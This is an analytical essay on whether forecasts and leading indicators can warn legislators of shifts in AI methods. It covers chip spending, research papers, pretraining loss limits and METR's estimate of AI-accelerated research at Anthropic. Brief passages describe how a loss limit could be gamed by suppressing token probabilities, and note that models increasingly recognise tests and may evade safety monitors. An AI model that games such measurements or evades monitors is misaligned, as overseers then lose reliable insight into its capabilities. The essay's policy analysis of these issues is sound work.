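| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
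| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (survey of forecasters) | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were further off than AI experts. The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these. The median answer was about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

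Todd attributes the wrong predictions partly to the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether it would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misread how test scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the same rate of progress takes it to about 8% the next year, not 6%.

An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts on various risks to predict how AI would score on three tests in mid-2025. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities between 7% and 20%, and experts gave them between 21% and 44%. AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

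Some forecasts, however, overestimated the pace of progress. By early 2026, progress on the measures for which *AI 2027* had made numerical predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by this point, so they predicted AI's economic effects better than its test scores.

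Todd's article is also a retrospective by someone who had argued for fast progress and who chose which forecasts to discuss. The tournament is better evidence because it had fixed its questions in advance, and it supports the same conclusion. Forecasts of capability since 2022 by people without a stake in an AI company or a particular scenario have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

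Forecasting errors are of some use to lawmakers if their direction is known. If independent forecasters usually predict that AI will gain an ability later than it does, a legislature can start work earlier than they recommend, though *AI 2027* is a reminder that the faster guess isn't always safer. Forecasts about which methods will work have no such pattern to correct for. Kaplan's team put too much weight on model size in 2020, and the pessimists of 2024 put too little on pretraining.

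In March 2025, Todd predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software around agents would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. This forecast of method has been more accurate than Todd's numbers for capability, which counts against the claim that capability is always easier to predict than method. But it succeeded by including every method then in use. A drafter who read it in 2025 would have known not to dismiss any of the four, and would still have had to guess which one should determine whether the law applied.

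## Leading indicators that outsiders can see

Lawmakers could tolerate snapshots that go out of date if something warned them of the next change in time to legislate. Leicht's third premise is that no leading indicator does this reliably. Some possible indicators are measurements that only AI companies hold, but a legislature could already follow public ones such as chip sales, research papers and the movement of researchers between companies.

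### Mitchell and Burns's list

Leading indicators come from economics. In the late summer of 1937, as the United States slid into one of its steepest recessions, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, which statistics would best show when the slump was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks, according to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1983). They compared about 500 monthly and quarterly series with past business cycles and kept the 21 they trusted most. The NBER published the list in May 1938. Recovery began in June, and the leading indicators on the list gave the first signs of it.

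Moore drew up a new list in 1950 from records that ended in 1938, then compared it with the six recessions between 1948 and 1975. The test was fair because none of the later data had influenced the list. The leading series turned down ahead of the economy 89% of the time, slightly more often than in the older records.

A combined index of the leading series declined nine times, but there were only six recessions. The other three declines came in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, when growth slowed but no recession followed. The amount of warning also varied widely. The index turned down 16 months before the economy peaked in August 1957, but four months after the peak of November 1973. Individual indicators also became obsolete. Mitchell and Burns had used the production of inner tubes, which followed car sales and tyre repairs closely until manufacturers introduced the tubeless tyre.

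The best-known descendant of these lists is the Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, an American business research group. It combines ten series, including building permits, share prices and weekly hours in manufacturing. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* gives its average lead as about seven months. The index signals a recession when most of its components are weakening and the index has fallen by more than a set amount over six months.

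The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index began signalling a recession in the summer of 2022. On 7 December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Board's projection that a recession would begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023, but none did. In its release on the December 2023 data, the Board still expected the economy to shrink in the middle of 2024. It withdrew the forecast on 20 February 2024, although CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession* reports that the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row. NBER, which keeps the official dates of American recessions, lists none after the one of February to April 2020.

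The recession signal came back in mid-2025. This time its publisher, The Conference Board (2025), disregarded it and said it expected slow growth but no recession. That forecast proved better than the signal. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) puts American growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.2%. But an indicator that works only when experienced people decide whether to believe it would be awkward to put in a statute.

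### Four tests for an AI indicator

The economists' experience suggests four tests for an AI indicator. It has to move when a change is coming, stay still otherwise, move early enough for someone to act, and be visible to a regulator.

How much warning an indicator must give depends on who is acting. A central bank can use seven months' warning because it can change interest rates at its next meeting. The duties in New York's RAISE Act begin 19 months after the legislature passed it. A regulator that can already change a threshold needs much less warning than a legislature that has to write a new law.

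Economists also had far more history to draw on. AI has had perhaps four changes of method since 2017 that mattered this much: large-scale pretraining of transformers, training to follow instructions, reasoning models, and arguably the recovery of pretraining in 2026. With so few cases, an indicator can easily fit all of them by luck. If a series unrelated to AI methods has a 50% chance of rising before any given change, it has a 1 in 16 chance of rising before all four. Anyone who searched 500 such series, the number of economic series Mitchell and Burns searched, would find about 31 that rose before every change but had no predictive value.

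Moore's milder version of this warning was that some of the top performers in any sample are there by chance and will do worse in the next one. An AI indicator therefore needs both a good record and a good reason why it should work.

### Chip sales and data-centre spending

Spending on computing power has the strongest case as a leading indicator, because developers have to buy or rent chips before they can train anything. It is also easy to observe, since the largest buyers and sellers are listed companies that must publish their accounts every three months.

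Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110% from a year earlier. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports. Its commitments to suppliers are an even earlier sign, since Nvidia makes them before it has chips to sell. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to a summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

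The buyers' accounts show the same trend. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes as nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

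Spending moves early and anyone can see it, but a rise in spending does not help forecast a change of method. Spending rose before reasoning models arrived and before pretraining recovered, and it kept rising almost continuously from 2023 whether or not a change was coming.

An analyst could look for sudden changes in growth, but these often have ordinary explanations. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion. Its finance chief, quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), cited late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut did not signal a change of plan.

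### The same chips do everything

Spending indicates how much computation companies will do but hardly anything about what kind, because they can use the same chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The kind of computation is what a drafter most needs to know, and even a perfectly timed jump in spending would not reveal it.

The owner of a cluster that can perform 10²⁷ operations in three months could use it for one pretraining run larger than any published estimate for a released model. By Ord's figures for a GPT-4-class model, and ignoring constant factors as he does, the same operations could instead produce about a trillion ordinary answers, or ten billion answers that are each a hundred times longer. The purchase order for the chips would be the same in all three cases, but a threshold on training compute would cover only the pretraining run.

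In July 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI started training on 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, then one of the largest clusters in the world. A year later, the company announced that it had used the enlarged cluster for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model, at a scale it had previously reserved for pretraining. Satellite images could have shown the construction from the first day, but not this change in how xAI used the cluster.

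Public accounts don't supply the missing information. The summary of Nvidia's filing divides data-centre revenue by type of customer, not between training and inference. Nvidia used to give a rough estimate of that split. In February 2024 it estimated that about 40% of its data-centre revenue over the past year had come from inference, and it gave much the same figure in May and August. These estimates were the closest thing to a public measure of method, and they barely changed in the months before the shift in method that came with OpenAI's release of o1 in September.

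Specialised hardware might be more revealing if companies bought different chips for different jobs. Google promoted its Ironwood chip as designed for inference, but announced it in April 2025, seven months after o1, so in that case the hardware followed the method. Regulators could also try to work out from a cluster's activity what its owner is using it for. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems, along with predicting future developments in AI.

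### The size and ownership of clusters

The layout of a cluster is slightly more informative than the amount spent on it. Pretraining works best with very many chips close together and connected by fast links, while a company can answer users' queries from many smaller sites. If the industry stopped building giant campuses and instead built hundreds of modest data centres near cities, that would be a reason to expect less pretraining.

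But the owner of a big cluster can use it for small jobs or rent it out in pieces, as Leicht points out. In the summer of 2024, the Memphis cluster, then the most conspicuous new AI facility in the world, would have misled observers into expecting the next gains to come from bigger pretraining runs. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced reasoning models, which improved performance by other means.

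Ownership has a similar weakness, because the company that owns the chips is often not the one that trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied heavily on data centres belonging to others. The summary of Nvidia's filing suggests that ownership is also spreading. Buyers other than the very large cloud companies accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up 195% in a year. Judging by the growth rates, their share rose from roughly 31% to 44%. The category combines specialised AI cloud companies with industrial firms and other businesses, so it is impossible to tell how much of this computing power ended up with AI developers, or which ones.

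### Research papers and researchers

Papers are a much more specific indicator than chips because they describe methods, often years before anyone sells a product based on them. Most AI papers are also free to read. Whittlestone and Clark's plan for governments to monitor AI includes tracking them.

An example from Whittlestone and Clark shows how hard it is to forecast from publication counts. They cite an analysis in which robotics and machine learning papers had grown fastest between 2015 and 2020, while computer vision made up 31.7% of all AI papers in 2020. A government that followed those numbers would have prepared for advances in robotics and computer vision, but the largest change of the next three years came from language models. This criticism is a little unfair, since "machine learning" includes much of the work behind language models, though it also includes nearly everything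 else in AI. The paper also mentions scaling laws as a sign that progress was partly predictable, and recommends tracking data, computing costs and talent as well.

Paper counts also depend on what researchers are free to publish. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. The largest companies now publish their most important work late or not at all, which makes paper counts a worse indicator for the developers that ambitious laws are meant to cover.

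Outsiders can infer what a lab is working on from whom it hires, even when it doesn't publish the research, because well-known specialists who change jobs usually keep their speciality. Jason Wei, the lead author of Google's best-known paper on step-by-step reasoning, joined OpenAI in early 2023. Noam Brown followed that July from Meta, where he had built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. He wrote publicly that he would try to make the methods behind such programs general. Game-playing programs perform much better with more computing time before each move. Brown suggested that a language model might be worth using even if it became a thousand times slower and more expensive, and the industry later moved broadly in that direction.

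Hiring is hard to interpret because many other people also changed jobs. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection. That August, Google brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Both moves were far bigger news than Brown's, but an outsider would have learned very little from them about which method would work next. Hiring seems to be a decent signal for somebody who already knows which researchers to watch.

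### What the public knew before o1

Leicht thinks nobody could have foreseen reasoning models from publicly traceable compute, and the flat share of Nvidia's revenue from inference supports that. The claim that papers supported only a rough hunch needs closer examination, because much information was already public before OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024.

In October 2021 OpenAI published a paper on school mathematics problems in which one model wrote many solutions to each problem and a second model chose the best. A model with 6 billion weights did slightly better this way than one with 175 billion that answered once. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google found that a large model's score on the same problems rose from 18% to 57% when the examples in its prompt included the intermediate steps. That March, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own reasoning, keeping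 only the attempts that reached the right answer. All the main ingredients of a reasoning model were therefore in print two and a half years before o1. A careful reader at the end of 2022 could have concluded that extra computation at the time of use helps with mathematics, but expecting it to become a main source of progress across the industry would have gone beyond the evidence.

By the summer of 2023, a careful reader had enough evidence to say that OpenAI was investing seriously in reasoning and might build a product on it, but not when. In May OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions to 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. Brown joined OpenAI in July.

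In November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some staff had warned the board about a project called Q*, which could solve certain mathematics problems. Reuters could not verify what the project could do. The report correctly indicated where the technology was heading, but it prompted so many wild theories that a sober reader might well have trusted the subject less afterwards.

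Clear warning came only in the last three months. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that letting models think for much longer could be worth as much as a very large increase in training. In July Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told its staff it was close to a level of AI it called "Reasoners", and Reuters described a reasoning project codenamed Strawberry. In August researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind showed that a model given extra inference could sometimes beat one 14 times larger. By the end of that month *The Information* had reported that a release might come in the autumn. By then a careful reader would have thought a reasoning model likely.

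California's legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August, two weeks before the release. The bill still identified dangerous models by training compute and training cost. The newspaper reports were available to legislators, but no one could have redesigned the bill's scope in its last six weeks based on just a codename.

So Leicht is too dismissive of the research record, which gave more than a rough hunch by mid-2023. Whether anyone could have used it is another matter, because reasoning had a lot of competition. These lines of work all looked promising to serious people in the same period:

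- In December 2021 DeepMind matched GPT-3 on some tests with a model 25 times smaller that looked up passages in an enormous database.
- In December 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a replacement for backpropagation.
- In the spring of 2023 a program called AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 give itself tasks, became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Tree of Thoughts, from May 2023, had a model search through branching plans, and raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%.
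- Mamba, the state-space design of December 2023, promised to replace attention.
- In April 2024 there was great excitement about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put adjustable curves where ordinary networks have weights.

None of the six had become a main source of progress in leading models by the time o1 appeared, though Mamba and autonomous agents did matter later in different forms. A reader who gave all seven ideas equal odds would have put reasoning at about 14%. That figure depends on the list, which leaves out many lesser-known failures and could just as easily have had 20 entries. Nobody keeps a register of promising ideas that came to nothing, so the successful papers look like better predictors now than they did when they came out.

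An outsider who picked the right idea could still have got the details wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* made it seem that progress would depend on paying people to check individual reasoning steps, which is slow and expensive. A drafter might have concluded that only the richest companies could build reasoning models, and that labelled data was the indicator to watch. OpenAI has never published its full method for o1. But when DeepSeek described R1 in January 2025, it reported that rewarding individual steps had not worked well, while simple checks of the final answer had. The method was cheap enough for several companies to copy within months. For a law, that difference matters more than whether the drafter had predicted that reasoning would be important.

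### How often an alarm would be right

Some arithmetic shows what a fairly good indicator would be worth. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a shift that matters to the law begins in 10% of quarters, or once every two and a half years. An indicator raises an alarm before 70% of these shifts, and also in 20% of the quarters when nothing is coming. Over 1,000 quarters this gives:

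| | Shift coming | No shift coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Silence | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance of a shift is 28% (70 out of 250) after an alarm and 4% (30 out of 750) without one. The indicator is useful because an alarm nearly triples the original 10% chance. But 72% of alarms are false, because quarters without a shift are much more common than quarters with one.

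A better indicator would mainly need to give fewer false alarms. If it caught every shift but kept the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a shift after an alarm would still be only 36%. If it still missed 30% of shifts but gave false alarms in 5% of quarters without a shift, instead of 20%, that chance would be 61%. Chip spending is up in every quarter, so seeing it up leaves the chance at 10%, the same as before.

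Combining two indicators helps if they are independent. Two simultaneous alarms of the original quality would then bring the chance to about 58%. But public signals about AI are rarely independent. Brown's move to OpenAI, the company's papers and the leaks about Strawberry all reflected one research programme, and counting them as three independent alarms would have made a forecaster far too confident.

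A 28% chance that a shift will follow an alarm is enough to justify steps that cost little and that a later legislature can undo. A committee could hold hearings, ask companies what they are working on, or fund a regulator to hire people who understand the new method. Its staff could draft an alternative definition of a covered model and keep it ready. As a rough guide, a step is worth taking after an alarm if its benefit when a shift comes is more than about 2.6 times its cost when none does (72 divided by 28), and preparation often meets that test.

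An alarm that is probably false usually doesn't justify rewriting the scope of a statute. A legislature that responded by replacing its training threshold with one for inference would impose new costs on many companies and might exempt the most heavily trained models. It also couldn't work out the new scope from the alarm, which gives a 28% chance that something will change. For that it needs the chance that a particular method will take over, which must be lower. A silent indicator is little reason to relax, because a 4% chance of a shift each quarter amounts to about a 15% chance of at least one in a year without alarms.

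### Ruling possibilities out

Defenders of public indicators can reply that this is the wrong standard. A drafter who can't identify the next method may still be able to rule out some futures, and it is easier to write a statute for three possible industries than for ten.

Leicht accepts part of this. He thinks the scale of the build-out makes it unlikely that AI development will become highly decentralised, with thousands of small groups able to train leading models on modest equipment. Spending figures since he wrote strengthen his point. Four companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in a year, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the best AI to run on a few office computers. They could be wrong, as Japan's planners were about specialised machines in the 1980s, but they have more information than most and are risking their own money. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash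 left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to the Fortune reporting that Chittum quotes.

Spending also limits the size of training runs, because a developer cannot use more chips than it can get. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers used that limit to predict roughly when the largest pretraining runs would return. This is the best example so far of public evidence about chips helping someone forecast a method, but the method was already well known, and the same approach would not have predicted reasoning models.

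Lawmakers can be fairly confident that a small number of companies will continue to control most of the world's AI chips for the next few years, because data centres take years to build and stay in use for longer. They can rely on that when they write rules about the security of large data centres or about the companies that own them.

Lawmakers need more caution when writing rules about who can build a dangerous model. DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance within about four months even though chip ownership was concentrated, and developers can train a strong model on rented chips without owning a data centre. Public spending figures suggest that thousands of leading developers are unlikely, but they are a poor guide to whether there will be three or fifteen. A statute written for three large American companies could fail badly if there are fifteen developers.

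## Leading indicators measured inside the laboratories

AI companies know much more about their own progress than outsiders can learn from chip sales and research papers. They know how well a model performs months before they release it, which jobs their chips are running, and how much of their research AI already does. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published some of this information, and Anthropic let outside evaluators see a good deal more. There is now some evidence on whether a lawmaker with inside data would have had enough warning of a change in method.

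### Pachocki's common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss series on 22 November 2026, he proposed that AI companies adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He thinks a model gets its intelligence from learning to predict text, which is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it. The other methods developers use, in his view, mostly harness that intelligence. Under his proposal, companies would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

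Each promise would last until the companies reached a concrete milestone, after which they would set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current ways of auditing models to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

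Going from 0.76, the level of OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate of improvement since February 2026, but almost three years at the rate of the preceding years. The amount of warning therefore depends on the rate of improvement, which has already changed once without notice.

The compute thresholds in existing laws go out of date as methods improve. A limit on loss would avoid this problem, because a limit of 0.70 would cover any model that reached it, however little compute it took. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who for this reason thinks loss is a much better basis than compute alone.

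### Why loss can move before ability

A company can measure a model's loss earlier than it can measure what the model is able to do. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate the loss before a large training run starts, and can check it at any point during the run. The raw model is hard to use, so tests of its abilities don't mean much until after weeks or months of reinforcement learning and other post-training. Companies often then use the model internally for a while, and most outsiders can test it only after release. 机器之心 points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts both include a model from November 2026 that neither company had released.

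Abilities can also appear more suddenly than loss falls, because small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes 37%. The success rate almost triples, though a test of single steps would show little improvement. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, so loss can fall for some time before anyone sees a new ability.

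Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Forecasting a particular ability is harder, since loss and the score on any one test are often irregularly related. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) predicts test scores directly from the training budget, without using loss. A simple formula fit the results on several popular tests well, provided that the ratio of training text to weights stayed fixed. This is encouraging for a company planning its next model by the same recipe, but less useful to a lawmaker worried about a change of recipe.

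### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, published on 4 December, compares loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report the figures below. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores for the same models as a check on Anthropic's numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
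|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

The two indices agree closely, so Kaplan's argument does not depend on Anthropic's way of scoring. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 16.6 points a year, so 22 points is about sixteen months of progress. Lorica notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An official who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed the largest change of method in recent years.

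GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, which makes it even harder to use loss as a limit. If the companies had agreed not to release models with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss usually has at least some minimum level of ability, but that its loss does not show how capable it could be.

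The same table also contains evidence for Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training it gave o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored about 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a fair guide to performance when developers treat their models similarly after pretraining. Kaplan's examples are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal was a little more complex. It based limits on loss "and other measurements", and Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties.

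### One limit for several companies

The companies' published losses cannot be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token.

For example, suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One cuts the file into 250 tokens and gets an average loss of 0.80 per token. The other cuts it into 320 tokens and gets 0.625. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second model's company would have to stop. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, giving 0.2 for both. OpenAI employees quickly responded to the criticism, saying that such adjustments were not hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

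A common test text would solve the other half of the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could produce one fairly easily. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

Pachocki also cautions that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on such a text. If the minimum were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would be 38% of the improvement still possible through better training. If it were 0.30, the same drop would be only 13%. A committee choosing the limit would therefore not know how much of the possible improvement it was permitting.

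### When a measure becomes a limit

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it. Companies normally want their models' loss to look low, but under a limit they would want it to look high, which may be easier to arrange. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely reducing the abilities anyone cares about.

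Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would catch that at once, but a company could use a milder version. Suppose it trains a model with a true loss of 0.68 to give a probability of one in a billion to some harmless kind of token that makes up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens has a loss of 20.7, which raises the average to about 0.88. The model would then look about as advanced as GPT-4.5, although its true loss puts it in Pachocki's dangerous window.

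Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly to bring out whatever the company had suppressed. But companies also change their tokenizers and training objectives for legitimate reasons, and Larsen and colleagues admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives.

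A limit on loss would not stop research either. If a company's methods became three times as efficient during a one-year pause, it could get three times as much from the same chips as soon as the limit ended, and a competitor could steal the improved methods in the meantime. Kaplan raises a similar concern, and adds that companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the less safe way to make a model more capable. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, that AI could then build a smarter one despite the limit.

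They support the proposal anyway. In the simple version they assess, for at least the next few months, nobody trains a model with a lower loss than today's best. They want AI development to slow down now because they consider alignment, security and society's preparations all inadequate, so exactly where the limit is set matters less to them. Nearly every way of slowing AI leaves some unused progress that could later come in a burst. Slowing does net harm only if that burst does more harm than the extra time did good, and the burst may never come if the limits last or companies lift them gradually. Other people would probably notice gross cheating, and the companies could then amend the standard, using the incomplete limit as a basis for a better one.

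I find most of this persuasive as a case for a voluntary agreement among a few companies that want it to work. It is weaker as a model for legislation, because much of it relies on people noticing problems and revising the rule. Larsen and colleagues also support the proposal as it stands only if there is a reasonable third party to settle disputes, and Pachocki's post does not name one.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures. According to Faisal, these are a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A score for a finished model includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but a company has it only after most of the training is over, so the change would give up some of the early warning that made loss attractive.

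### Loss and capability scores disagree

OpenAI's loss showed a sharp break in 2026 that did not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index. In 2024, both indexes showed a break that did not appear in the loss. Someone tracking only the loss or only the indexes would have missed one of the two most recent changes of method.

METR's researchers had expected the indices to reflect the improvement in loss to some extent, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a drop of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of about 9 points on Epoch's index. At that rate, the loss improvement on Cotra and Denain's fitted line between February and September 2026 would correspond to a gain of about 30 points. OpenAI's best score rose by 14 points between GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-6 Astra in September. Two models are a weak basis for this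 estimate, but the difference between 30 and 14 points is large.

This could be because OpenAI's models relied more on long answers before 2026, as METR suggested on 5 December. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, as Techkoll notes, so better pretraining and better use of long answers both raise the score. In an invented example, better pretraining might add 3 points a year before 2026 and 9 in 2026, while better use of long answers adds 12 and then 6. The index would then rise by 15 points a year in both periods, but the loss would show a dramatic break.

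The explanation covers only the gap between OpenAI's loss data and the two indices. METR published it as a research note, an unfinished update that gets less review than METR's reports and may not represent the organisation's view. If the explanation is right, the 2026 break should appear in tests that allow only a short answer.

Another possibility is that the indices have become less sensitive at the top. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This would be expected as models improve, because a test cannot show much progress once models solve nearly all of it, and harder tests are expensive to calibrate against people. To time three experts on each of 100 week-long tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for about 12,000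 hours of skilled work, or six years of one person's time, and the models might have improved again before the work was finished.

Together, the two kinds of measurement indicate roughly which stage of training is producing gains, which chip sales cannot do. If ability rises while loss stays flat, the gains are coming from somewhere other than pretraining, and if loss drops sharply, pretraining is improving again. A regulator with both series could have noticed in 2025 that a rule based on pretraining was becoming less effective, and in 2026 that pretraining mattered again.

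### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research, new methods of every kind may arrive sooner, and assessments of current methods may go out of date sooner. Lawmakers therefore have reason to track the speed-up even if they have no interest in any particular technique. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

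METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work. METR mainly compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

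| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower industry-wide figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

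That attribution is the weakest part, because METR itself thinks other factors probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. One may be Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects. However, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further.

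Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might have disagreed as well.

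### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy already uses AI's acceleration of AI research as a trigger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the trigger is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed this threshold by November.

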